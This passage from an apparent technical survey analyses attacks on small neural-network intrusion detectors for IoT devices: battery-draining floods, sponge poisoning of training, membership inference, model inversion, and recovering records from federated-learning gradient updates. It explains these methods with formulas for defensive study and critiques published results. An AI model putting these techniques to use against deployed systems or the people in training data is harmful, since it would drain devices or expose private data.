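| Ibrahim and colleagues, above idle | 0.61 mJ | about 1.9 million | 0.02 mJ |

The choice of software library alone can change energy use tenfold. With optimised code, a device that wakes up to classify a record needs roughly 0.4 to 1 mJ (a millijoule is a thousandth of a watt for one second). If the processor is already awake, classification may add far less.

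Battery life is the usable energy divided by the average power:

battery life = usable energy / (energy per record × records per second + all other power)

A 2,000 mAh battery at 3.7 V provides about 20,000 J if a quarter of its capacity is held back for ageing and self-discharge. At one record per second, the detector alone would use up that energy in 238 days at 0.97 mJ per record, or 523 days at 0.44 mJ.

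Many devices use so much power for other things that the detector barely shortens battery life. In *Empowering IoT Security* (2026), an intrusion detector on an ESP32, a common Wi-Fi microcontroller, drew about 0.355 W at baseline and 0.630 W while filtering traffic. The baseline alone would empty the same battery in under 16 hours, and adding a detector that uses 1 mW would shorten that by about three minutes.

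The budget also leaves out calculating the 115 statistics. Preparing the input can take more energy than running the neural network. In *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes* (Karic, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025), a device that recognised bird calls used about 88% of its processing energy to prepare the audio and less than 2.5% to run the network. Traffic statistics need far less arithmetic than audio, but the device has to update them for every packet.

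### Sending the record instead

A device can also leave the classification to a gateway. The record's 115 numbers take up 460 bytes at 32 bits each. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 0.31 mJ for sending 512 bytes by Bluetooth once a second, which is less than the 0.4 to 1 mJ for waking up and classifying the record locally. If the processor is already awake for another task, local classification would use much less energy than sending the record, at about 0.02 mJ.

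*A Capsule-Sized Multi-Wavelength Wireless Optical System for Edge-AI-Based Classification of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for local processing. A swallowable sensor used 0.091 µAh a minute when it classified data itself and over 50 times as much when it sent the data by Bluetooth. But in the local mode the sensor ran one inference and then slept, whereas in the Bluetooth mode its processor ran for the whole minute.

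Radio uses far more energy over long distances. Karic and colleagues measured about 127 mJ for sending one byte over LoRaWAN, a long-range network for sensors, at its fastest setting. The transmission itself used only a quarter of that, and listening for replies used most of the rest. LTE-M, a mobile network for sensors, took about 1.5 J. One LoRaWAN message therefore uses as much energy as classifying 130 to 290 records, so a remote sensor should run the detector itself and send only alarms.

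This means that false alarms use energy. At one record per second and a false alarm rate of 1%, sending the 864 daily alarms by LoRaWAN would use about 110 J, more than the 38 to 84 J a day that the detector uses. An attacker who can trigger false alarms can therefore drain the battery without changing how the network computes. Combining the alarms into one message an hour would reduce this to about 3 J a day.

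An attacker can also drain the battery by sending more traffic. Scaling the same measurements gives a detection time of 6 to 9 ms per record, so a flood of more than about 170 packets a second would keep the processor busy all the time. The battery would then last two or three days instead of at least 238, not counting the energy used to receive the packets. A device can limit the drain by classifying only a sample of the records during a flood.

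### What defences add, and who pays

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven forward and backward passes per update instead of one. A forward and backward pass together take about three times as much arithmetic as classifying a record, so each use of a record in training takes as much arithmetic as about 33 classifications instead of three. Skipping the weight gradients during the attack steps, which don't use them, can reduce the 33 to about 23.

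Adversarial training uses little energy in a data centre. Suppose a computer draws 300 W, performs a trillion multiplications a second and goes through 80% of the N-BaIoT records 100 times. Ordinary training would take about two minutes and adversarial training about 20. The extra energy is roughly 325,000 J, or 0.09 kWh. If 10,000 devices use the finished detector, that is 33 J per device, less than each uses for one day of detection.

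If the device trains the network itself, as in federated learning, a single pass over 10,000 records with ordinary training would use as much energy as eight hours of detection at one record per second. With ten PGD steps, the pass would use as much energy as almost four days of detection. Both figures are probably too low, because training usually needs more precise numbers than 8-bit integers.

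Other defences use extra energy every time the device classifies a record. The table compares them by number of multiplications, except for the filter, which is compared by the increase in decision time that Debicha and colleagues reported for their own detectors. The battery life estimates assume that classifying a record without a defence takes 0.97 mJ, and they count only the energy used for classification.

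| Defence | Training cost | Cost per record | Battery life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 | 238 days |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 1 | 238 days |
| Adversarial training, hidden layers twice as wide | 39 | 3.5 | 67 days |
| Filter in front of the detector | 1, plus the filter | 2.3 | 104 days |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 5 | 48 days |

Adversarial training does not increase the device's energy use as long as the network stays the same size. If it needs a larger network, as the image experiments of Rice and colleagues suggest, the device uses more energy on every record. Doubling the width of the hidden layers raises the number of multiplications from 64,000 to about 226,000, because most of the weights connect one hidden layer to the next.

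A majority vote like the one in N-BaIoT uses almost no extra energy, because it counts classifications the device has already made, but it delays the alarm.

A device could save energy by checking each record with a simple rule and running the network only on suspicious ones. But its energy use then depends on the input, and a sender who makes every record look suspicious can force the device to run the network on all of them. Sponge attacks exploit the same kind of dependence inside the network.

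### Training a network to waste energy

A sponge attack can target a model's inputs or its training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) notes that an attacker who uses sponge inputs must keep producing them to sustain the slowdown. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), an attacker without access to the weights usually needs a genetic algorithm and many queries to do this. The survey also describes a less demanding method for images by Müller and others, who used nearly uniform pictures with a little random noise.

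Sponge poisoning instead changes the training so that the finished network uses more energy on ordinary inputs. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, applied it to networks that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors. Their attacker controls the training, perhaps because the device's maker has outsourced it, and replaces the usual loss L with

L_sponge = L − λE

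where E is approximately the number of non-zero activations (outputs of units) and λ sets how much they count. Because training minimises the loss, the minus sign rewards the network for keeping more units active. An exact count would jump from 0 to 1 and give training no slope to follow, so the attack uses a smooth version. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, give it as

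E = Σ φ² / (φ² + σ)

summed over all activations φ. With σ at 0.00001, the value that Hasan and colleagues used, an activation of 0 adds nothing, 0.001 adds 0.09, 0.01 adds 0.91 and 0.1 adds 0.999. Training can therefore collect most of the reward by making many activations slightly positive, which need not change the network's answers much. The formula has the same shape as the penalty in the memory-saving network of Zakariyya and colleagues, but theirs applies to weights and pushes them towards zero.

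### Only some chips save energy on zeros

A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and multiplying that zero by a weight adds nothing to the next layer. An ordinary microcontroller running a standard library performs the multiplication anyway. The detector's 64,000 multiplications therefore take almost the same time however many of its units are active, so sponge poisoning should have almost no effect on the energy budget above.

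Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero. Suppose half of the detector's hidden units output zero for a typical record. The first layer still needs all 14,720 of its multiplications, because its inputs are traffic statistics rather than hidden-unit outputs, but the later layers need only half of their 49,280, which brings the total to 39,360. If poisoning makes 90% of the units active, the total rises by 50%, to about 59,000. The total cannot exceed 64,000, the number needed when nothing is skipped.

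Estimates for actual chip designs indicate how much an attack could increase power use. *A Low-Power Accelerator for Deep Neural Networks with Enlarged Near-Zero Sparsity* (2017) estimates that skipping zeros cut its design's power from 59 to 38 mW. An attack that removed every zero could therefore raise the power by at most 55%. Skipping very small values as well lowered the power to 31 mW. This would also hinder the attack, because slightly positive activations would still be skipped. Another accelerator, Cnvlutin, halved energy use on average, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, so an attack might at worst double it.

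An accelerator may also save energy in ways other than skipping zeros. The one that Ibrahim and colleagues tested used about a seventh of the energy of the processor beside it, but they do not attribute this to skipping zeros. To estimate the risk, a manufacturer would need to know how much of the saving depends on zeros.

### Testing the attack on wearable sensing

Hasan and colleagues used two datasets of smartphone motion data, UCI HAR and MotionSense. They trained each network with the sponge loss on none, 10% or all of the training data. Energy and delay rose with the share of poisoned data. Accuracy fell significantly on both datasets at 10% and recovered at larger shares.

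That fall is a problem for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, because a customer who tests the finished network would have reason to reject the one with 10% poisoned data. Hasan and colleagues suggest that poisoning a larger share of the data works as regularisation, which may explain the recovery. But poisoning all of the data requires control of the whole training process, which is plausible for a dishonest training company and much less so for one participant among many. The attacker also has to change the loss, which someone who only supplies sensor records cannot do.

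The energy measurements are even weaker. Hasan and colleagues ran the networks on a Windows computer with a Core i7 processor and a desktop graphics card, not on a wearable. They measured energy with CodeCarbon, a program that estimates software's energy use and emissions, and some readings were at or near zero. They acknowledge that the amounts may have been too small for the tool to measure. CodeCarbon reports energy in kilowatt-hours, and 1 mJ is less than a billionth of a kilowatt-hour.

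A desktop computer also should not show much of the effect, because PyTorch, the software used in the experiment, normally multiplies by zero as it would by any other number. Making more units active should therefore hardly change the time or energy. Temperature, background programs or the order of the runs could have caused the increase instead.

The same objection applies to the proposed defence, pruning the network after training. Hasan and colleagues removed between 10% and 50% of either the individual weights or the units. Removing 10% of the units lowered energy and delay considerably, with similar accuracy. Removing weights shortened the delay more consistently than removing units. This is the opposite of what one would expect on a desktop, because setting a weight to zero leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, while removing a unit reduces it.

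Pruning could still save energy on suitable hardware. Removing about 10% of the units in each hidden layer of the botnet detector would cut its multiplications by 17%, to about 53,000, on any chip. But to work as a defence against poisoning, pruning has to narrow the gap in energy use between poisoned and clean networks, and in the experiment it lowered energy use for both.

Removing individual weights saves energy only on chips that skip zero weights, and it may not deactivate the units that the attack activated. A more direct countermeasure would be to train the network further with the sign of E reversed. *Minimizing Energy Consumption of Deep Learning Models by Energy-Aware Training* (2023) uses this reversed loss to save energy, but not to repair poisoned networks. The owner would need training data and a trustworthy place to train.

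### Poisoned networks on two phones

Wang and colleagues had already tested sponge poisoning on two phones in 2023. One had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, then Qualcomm's latest, and the other an older Snapdragon 845. They trained MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, with the sponge loss on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training data. The phones then classified images continuously in flight mode with the screen dimmed. The table shows how much battery each test used.

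| Strength of the attack (λ) | Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | Snapdragon 845 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean network | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% |
| 10 | 20% | 19% |
| 20 | 21% | 18% |

Battery use rose by almost a third on the newer phone. Wang and colleagues conclude that modern chips with better accelerators are more vulnerable, but draw no firm conclusion about the older phone.

The researchers' own voltage and current readings give a different result. Multiplying average power by running time gives about 14,100 J for the clean network on the newer phone and 14,400 J for the most strongly poisoned one, an increase of only 2%. These figures leave out the first ten rounds, which were recorded separately, but including them barely changes the result. With λ at 10, the poisoned network used about 4% less energy than the clean one. For MobileNetV2, an older classifier, reported battery use on this phone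 rose from 16% to 20%, although the energy calculated from the readings fell by about 1%.

The poisoned MobileNetV3 drew 12% more power but finished 9% sooner, whereas a sponge attack should make it slower. Heat may be the reason. Phones slow their processors when they get hot, so a phone that started the test cooler could run faster at higher power and use nearly the same total energy.

The recorded currents imply that both tests used about 23% of the newer phone's 4,600 mAh battery, whereas the battery percentages indicate 16% and 21%. The percentages are not reliable enough to outweigh the current readings, although those come from the phone's own sensors and may also be inaccurate. The experiment therefore does not establish that poisoning increased energy use by a third.

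The argument about accelerators also has a gap. Wang and colleagues mention a Samsung chip whose efficiency rose from 3.6 to 11.5 trillion operations per second per watt when 75% of a network's weights were zero. Sponge poisoning mainly adds non-zero activations, so it would not remove a saving that comes from zero weights.

### Measuring it on embedded hardware

Nobody seems to have published measurements of a sponge attack on a microcontroller. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) attacks spiking neural networks, whose units cause work only when they send a brief pulse. These networks are a natural target because more pulses mean more operations, even without a special check for zeros. But the paper calculates the increase in energy from the number of operations instead of measuring it on a device.

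The equipment for such a test exists. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a standard set of tests for small devices, uses a separate monitor that powers the board and measures its energy use. It repeats the inference for at least ten seconds, because a single inference uses too little energy to measure, and reports the median of five runs. *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025) warns that the readings may still include some work before and after the inference. This should affect clean and poisoned networks about equally.

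For a fair comparison, researchers would run a clean and a poisoned network of the same size on the same records, alternating between them so that heat affects both. They would do this once on an ordinary microcontroller, where the difference in energy use should be close to zero, and once on an accelerator that skips zero activations. An increase on the accelerator alone would be good evidence that the attack works as its designers intended.

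## Membership inference: what a trained model reveals about its data

A trained detector's outputs can show which traffic records it learnt from, even though it stores only weights. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. This can succeed because networks tend to be more confident and accurate on their training records than on new ones.

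### What is private in a traffic record

The attacker already knows what the record contains and learns only that it belongs to a particular dataset, so the harm depends on what the people in that dataset have in common. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on patients with one disease, where membership can reveal that a person has it.

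Whether a single network flow was in the training data is seldom sensitive. Nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that one record of a Mirai flood helped to train a detector, and N-BaIoT has so many near copies of each flood record that identifying one as training data reveals very little. Sensor records can reveal more. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Indoor Location Models* points out that accumulated location data show people's patterns of behaviour.

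Revealing that a device was in the training data could harm its owner if the dataset covers only devices infected by a botnet, or only wearables from a clinical trial. Revealing that a household was included could also cause harm if, for example, an electricity company trained the model on customers who were behind on their bills. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues, 2026) treats merely confirming that someone took part as a breach in fields such as healthcare and smart metering.

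Membership is hardly secret in a device recogniser with one output per device, such as the network for 45 Raspberry Pis, because the recogniser is meant to show whether a device is one it was trained on.

### Learning from shadow models

An attacker who doesn't know the target's training records cannot directly observe how the target responds to them. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training "shadow" models, which imitate the target but have training data that the attacker knows. The attacker queries each shadow model with records from its training data and with other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out" accordingly. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish the two kinds of output, and gives it the target's output for the record in question.

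The shadow models need data similar to the target's. An attacker who has none can start from random records and keep changing them until the target classifies them with enough confidence. In a test with shopping records, this took 156 queries per synthetic record. Precision (the share of "member" guesses that were correct) was 89.6%, compared with 93.5% using real data. But the attack found only about half of the members, and it did badly on classes with few training records because the search rarely produced good examples of them.

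### Guessing "member" when the model is right

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analysed a much simpler attack. For classifiers, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly, and that it was not if the model labels it incorrectly. The attacker needs one query and the record's true label.

They measure success by the attacker's advantage, the share of members called "member" minus the share of non-members called "member". Under this rule, the first share is the model's accuracy on its training data and the second is its accuracy on new data. Therefore

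advantage = training accuracy − accuracy on new data = generalisation gap

Suppose a detector is 99% accurate on its training data and 92% accurate on new data. The advantage is 0.99 − 0.92 = 0.07. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attacker correctly identifies 990 members and 80 non-members, so 53.5% of the guesses are right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In practice, members are usually rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 households supplied one record each, the rule would correctly classify 990 of them as members but would also misclassify 91,080 other households. Only 1.1% of those classifications would be correct, barely more than the 1% expected by chance.

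An attacker with many records from one household can infer membership far more accurately than an attacker with a single record. Suppose the attacker has 100 records, either all or none of which were in the training data, and guesses "member" if the model labels at least 97 correctly. If the model's mistakes are independent, this rule identifies 98% of member households and wrongly labels 4% of other households as members. Records from one home resemble one another, so a real attack would be weaker, but a household can still be at risk even when each of its records reveals almost nothing.

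The relevant gap is then between households inside and outside the training data, and a random split of records cannot measure it. For example, the single-device autoencoders of Rey and colleagues raised far more false alarms on a new device than on the one they were trained on. A few dozen normal records would be enough to tell a training device from a new one, although they might identify only the product and not the individual unit.

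### When the gap does not explain the leak

The table compares the simple rule with the shadow-model attack on classifiers that Shokri and colleagues trained through a Google service. Half of the records used to test the attacks were members, so the simple rule's precision is the classifier's training accuracy divided by the sum of its training and test accuracies.

| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision, simple rule (calculated) | Precision, shadow models |
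|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping, 20 classes | 100% | 78.1% | 56.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 59.1% | 86.0% |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 60.3% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 56.4% | 65.7% |

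The shadow models added almost nothing to the simple rule with two classes but were far better with 100 classes of shoppers, because the attacker could use 100 confidence scores instead of one. An intrusion detector that outputs only "normal" or "attack" resembles the two-class models, which is reassuring, but later attacks extract more from the same scores. In *meMIA*, Ullah, Aman and Sikdar report especially large improvements on datasets with few classes, although they tested none with fewer than four.

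Overfitting alone does not determine how much a model leaks about its training data. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) reached this conclusion after comparing nine attacks and six defences, and Shokri and colleagues had already found an example. Their 100-class model trained with Google's service had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than a model trained with Amazon's (34 points against 50), yet the attack's median precision was higher on the Google model (94% against 84%).

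A dishonest trainer can make a model leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues used a training program that added extra examples, computed from the real records with secret keys. To test whether a record was in the training data, anyone with the keys can compute the same examples and check whether the model gives the planted answers. On handwritten digits, this method identified nearly all members, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. A company that outsources training therefore cannot rule out a leak by checking that the gap between training and test accuracy is small.

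### Rare records

A small average accuracy gap can hide a large leak from a few records. Suppose 99% of a detector's records come from common devices, and the detector is equally accurate on training and new records from them. The other 1% come from an unusual medical sensor, for which the detector is 100% accurate on training records and 40% accurate on new ones. The overall gap is only 0.6 percentage points, but the attacker's advantage for the medical sensor is 60 points. A network can learn what a common camera's traffic looks like from thousands of other records, but it may have to memorise the records of a device for which it has only a few examples.

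The simple rule is also better at identifying non-members than members. In the example with 99% and 92% accuracy, a wrong label is eight times as likely for a non-member as for a member, but a correct label is almost equally likely for both. *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes this as a common weakness of earlier attacks, citing work that suggested calling them "non-membership inference".

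Researchers therefore increasingly measure how many members an attack identifies while mislabeling very few non-members. The attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) give each record a score, so the attacker can set a high threshold and label a record as a member only when the evidence is strong. An attack that identifies 1% of members and mislabels 0.01% of non-members has an average accuracy of only 50.5%. But if there are equally many of both, 99% of the records it labels as members are members.

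### Compressed networks for small devices

Compression limits what a network can memorise, so it might reduce what the network leaks about its training data. In *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) tested this on images, purchases and location records, but not on IoT traffic.

Pruning lowered accuracy and leakage. Retraining the pruned network to recover its accuracy made it leak more than the unpruned network, at least with moderate pruning. The researchers suggest this happened because fewer weights had to store the same information.

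Their own method, Gecko, replaces most weights and activations with −1 or +1, so a chip can use simple logic operations instead of multiplications. Distillation from a full-precision network then recovers some of the lost accuracy. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and the attack accuracy that the simple rule would achieve (50% plus half the generalisation gap).

| Network | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Simple rule (calculated) |
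|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NiN, full precision | 86.2% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| NiN, binary | 78.7% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| NiN, binary with distillation | 83.5% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| AlexNet, full precision | 80.3% | 60.4% | 58.8% |
| AlexNet, binary | 66.8% | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| AlexNet, binary with distillation | 73.5% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| VGG13, full precision | 89.0% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| VGG13, binary | 74.6% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
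| VGG13, binary with distillation | 81.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The generalisation gap accounts for most of the leakage in every row. Binary networks leaked less mainly because they fitted their training data less closely. Stopping a full-precision network earlier might have had a similar effect, but Duddu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

For the same reason, we can learn little about 8-bit detectors from these results. Rounding to 8 bits barely changes accuracy, so it probably has little effect on the gap or the leakage.

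The efficiency figures are also limited. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, binary weights reduced one network from 38.4 MB to 1.6 MB and another from 29.8 MB to 0.93 MB. Even the 0.93 MB network would not fit in the 512 KB of flash on a constrained device. Duddu and colleagues relied on earlier work, in which binary values cut memory traffic 32-fold, instead of measuring energy themselves.

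The Gecko paper concludes that Gecko is comparable to existing defences while using fewer resources. For AlexNet, however, training with differential privacy gave 79.3% accuracy and an attack accuracy of 52.8%. The model's accuracy was almost six percentage points higher than with Gecko, while the attack's accuracy was about one point higher. The paper does not state how strong the formal privacy guarantee was.

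All of these attacks used only the network's outputs. Someone who owns a device may also be able to extract the network's weights. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) notes that an attacker can then use the loss and gradients to improve the attack. Duddu and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which access to the weights brought no clear benefit, so hiding them may not help much.

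### Robust training can increase the leak

Adversarial training also fits the area around each training record, so each record has more influence on the finished network. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six kinds of robust training on images, and all six increased leakage. The worst case was a set of face photographs, where the attacker's advantage was 4.5 times as large as against an ordinary network.

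Their attack first perturbs the record with PGD and then checks how confident the network still is in the correct label. The network tends to stay more confident on members because it was trained on perturbed versions of them. The table shows the results for PGD-based adversarial training, in percentage points. The last column is the network's adversarial accuracy on training images minus that on new images.

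| Images | Advantage, ordinary network | Advantage, adversarially trained | Gap in adversarial accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yale Face | 11.7 | 37.7 | 21.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9 | 51.3 | 49.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the advantage nearly equals the gap in adversarial accuracy, as the simple rule predicts if the attacker guesses "member" whenever the network still labels the perturbed record correctly. Robust overfitting is therefore a privacy problem as well as a security one, and stopping training before adversarial accuracy declines should reduce both. These figures are for a well-informed attacker, since Song and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that worked best on the actual members and non-members.

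Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on IoT traffic. The effect could be smaller for a detector with two classes and millions of similar records, but the risk to rare devices would remain. A developer who already measures adversarial accuracy on training and new records could estimate the average leak from the difference between the two.

### Tests on intrusion detectors

Few researchers have run membership inference directly on intrusion detectors. In *Privacy Benchmarking of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ayoubi, Blanc and colleagues (2025) added privacy attacks to a tool for evaluating detectors because they found existing evaluations inconsistent and often inadequate.

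In *A Membership Inference and Adversarial Attack Defense Framework for Network Traffic Classifiers* (2024), which used two traffic datasets and four kinds of model, membership inference succeeded 64.9% of the time. If half of the tested records were members, the simple rule would need a generalisation gap of about 30 points to reach that rate. Either the models had overfitted badly or the attack used more information than whether each prediction was correct.

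The proposed defence adds different amounts of noise to different traffic features, depending on how much each contributes to the risk. It lowered the success rate of membership inference to 54.4% and the evasion rate of adversarial records from 86.1% to 23.2%, while accuracy changed by no more than 4.2%. One defence can therefore reduce both problems, unlike adversarial training of image classifiers. But 54.4% is an average, so a few records may still be exposed.

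Researchers have also tested generators of artificial traffic, which organisations might share instead of real recordings. In *Privacy Aware Generative Augmentation*, a membership attack did no better than chance, whether or not the generator had formal privacy protection. As the paper notes, this does not prove that nothing leaked. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) found that the risk varied widely between generators and datasets, so a reassuring result for one generator or dataset may not hold for another.

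### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D₁ and D₂ be datasets that differ in one record, M the randomised training procedure and S any set of possible models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₂) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows for a very small probability of a larger leak. With δ = 0, the share of members that an attacker correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members mistaken for members. At ε = 1, an attack that mistakes 0.1% of non-members for members can identify at most 0.27% of members. This limit applies to every record, including those from unusual devices, so it offers protection that a small generalisation gap does not.

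Yeom and colleagues showed that the attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This limit is 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1. Once ε is above 0.69, it exceeds 100 points and no longer constrains the attacker. Zaman and colleagues report that deep-learning studies accept values of ε up to 10. At ε = 10, the definition of differential privacy would allow an attack to identify every member while wrongly naming about 0.005% of non-members. Real attacks usually do much worse, but the formula no longer guarantees that they will.

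The usual guarantee also covers only a single record. If a home supplied 1,000 records, changing each one multiplies the limit by e^ε, so an ε of 0.01 per record becomes 10 for the household. To protect households, a developer has to treat all the records from one home as a single unit, which requires much more noise.

DP-SGD, the standard method for neural networks, limits each record's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise before updating the weights. The noise affects rare classes most. The BoT-IoT classifier has about 800 weights, and its roughly 2.9 million training records include only 370 normal ones. A batch of 10,000 would contain about one normal record and 5,250 DDoS records. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of C, its total length is about 28C. The DDoS gradients can add up to as much as 5,250C, far more than the noise, but the normal record contributes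 at most C. Further training helps average out the noise but uses more of the privacy budget.

Overall accuracy would barely show the damage, because so few test records are normal. Adding noise to the traffic features instead can also leave accuracy fairly high while making some rare attacks undetectable.

In their survey, Zaman and colleagues rate the computing and communication demands of differential privacy as low to moderate and consider it well suited to low-power devices. They rate the demands of cryptographic methods as moderate to very high. These are qualitative ratings, not energy measurements. If a server does the training, a network trained with DP-SGD needs no more energy per record on the device than an ordinary network of the same size. A device can also add noise to its own data before sending them, which removes the need to trust the server, but Zaman and colleagues note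 that this requires carefully balancing accuracy, energy, computation and communication.

Repeated retraining can reveal more about the records in the training data. Azizi and colleagues needed weekly retraining to keep recognising devices reliably. If a record stays in the training data all year and each retraining has an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 5.2. More precise accounting can give a lower total, but Zaman and colleagues warn that reporting only the ε for each round can greatly understate the long-term exposure.

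Simpler precautions can make the attack less accurate, but they offer no formal guarantee. Shokri and colleagues' attack on a shopping model with 100 classes was 92% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 66% when the model returned only the predicted label, and to 77% when the model was trained with a moderate penalty on large weights. The penalty also raised the model's test accuracy from 66% to 72%, so reducing overfitting improved both privacy and performance.

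### Model inversion

An attacker using membership inference tries to determine whether a known record was in the training data, whereas one using model inversion tries to reconstruct what an input or a class looks like. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes a model inversion attack by Fredrikson and others that recovered a recognisable face from a person's name and a face recogniser's confidence scores.

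Shokri and colleagues point out that such an attack produces roughly the average of a class, not a training record. Inverting the "Mirai" class of an intrusion detector would therefore reveal roughly what a Mirai flood looks like, which is already widely known. The face attack was harmful because each class was one person. A device recogniser may likewise have one class per device, so the average could reveal a particular device's fingerprint or a household's usual traffic. Returning only the label makes the attack harder, because the attacker can no longer see which changes to an input raise the model's confidence.

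## Joint learning across devices: dishonest members and leaking updates

Membership inference and model inversion both start from a finished model, usually one trained on records collected in one place. Federated learning trains a network without collecting the records. Each participant trains the network on its own records and sends the resulting weights to a server, which averages them and returns the average for the next round. Participants are often gateways or mobile base stations, because most connected devices are too weak to train a network.

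### Averaging three models

The standard method, federated averaging, calculates each weight w of the shared network from the participants' versions:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / n

Participant k has n_k records, and n is the total for all K participants. Suppose a doorbell, a thermostat and a baby monitor have each trained a copy of the same network and ended up with different values for one of its weights.

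| Device | Records | Value of the weight | Records × value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doorbell | 3,000 | 0.20 | 600 |
| Thermostat | 1,000 | 0.60 | 600 |
| Baby monitor | 6,000 | 0.30 | 1,800 |

The new value is 3,000/10,000 = 0.30. The server has to trust the record counts that the devices report. If the thermostat claimed 91,000 records, it would have 91% of the influence and raise the weight to 0.57.

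Rey and colleagues measured how much accuracy a detector loses under federated learning, using eight of the nine N-BaIoT devices as participants and the ninth as an unfamiliar device. Every participant had the same number of records, so an unweighted average was enough. When 95% of the traffic was normal, the federated classifier was 99.93% accurate on known devices and 99.38% on the new one. A classifier trained on the pooled records did almost no better, at 99.93% and 99.42%.

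Training that classifier involved averaging the participants' models after every small batch, so each participant made 39,500 uploads of up to 94 kB, or 3.7 GB in total. Averaging only 30 times cut this to 2.8 MB with similar accuracy, but required more computation. Rey and colleagues reported a 3.75-fold increase, but they counted training steps, and each step now processed 64 records instead of eight. Participants went through their data 120 times instead of four, so computation rose about 30-fold.

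This hardly matters to a base station. For a battery-powered device, the Bluetooth and microcontroller measurements used earlier for the energy budget suggest that exchanging 3.7 GB in each direction would take roughly 4,500 J, if receiving uses as much energy as sending. The extra training would take 4,000 to 9,000 J, so averaging less often may not save any energy.

### A test on four small computers

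Zakariyya and colleagues ran federated training on four Gigabyte mini PCs connected wirelessly to a laptop server. Their efficient neural network used 6.05% less memory and took 15.84% less time than the ordinary one.

The paper also reports savings of 79.54% in memory and 21.91% in time, but these come from simulated participants in a single Python program. The two figures seem to come from different datasets, since the first matches the SimpleHome 1003 camera and the second is closest to the thermostat. Across the nine simulated datasets, the savings ranged from 73 to 81% in memory and from 13 to 22% in time. The time saving therefore persisted on real computers, but most of the memory saving disappeared, probably because the operating system and Python libraries take up most of a real computer's memory, whatever happens to the network's weights.

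The test provides little evidence about detection, because the federated accuracies on the botnet data match the base rates, as the centrally trained ones did. The results on handwritten digits are more informative, but the ordinary fully connected network reached only 34.64% in simulation. Such networks usually exceed 90%, so the comparison makes the efficient version look better than it should. Mini PCs that run Ubuntu are also far more powerful than the constrained devices the method is meant for.

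### Recovering a record from an update

A server that never receives a record can sometimes calculate it from the update. Suppose a gateway computes its update from a single record x, and the network's first layer is fully connected. For unit i in that layer, the weighted sum of the 115 features plus the constant bᵢ, called the bias, is

zᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢ,₁₁₅x₁₁₅ + bᵢ

Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss L rises with zᵢ. Raising the bias by a small amount raises zᵢ by the same amount, while raising the weight Wᵢⱼ raises zᵢ by xⱼ times as much. The gradients are therefore

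∂L/∂bᵢ = gᵢ and ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢxⱼ

Dividing the gradient for weight j by the bias gradient gives xⱼ. If the bias gradient is 0.02 and the gradients for the first two weights are 0.008 and 0.015, the first two features are 0.40 and 0.75. A single unit gives all 115 features exactly, as long as its bias gradient is not zero. A ReLU unit that outputs zero has a zero gradient, so the server picks an active one. If the gateway sends new weights after one plain gradient step, the server can divide the changes in the weights by the change in the bias, and the step size cancels out.

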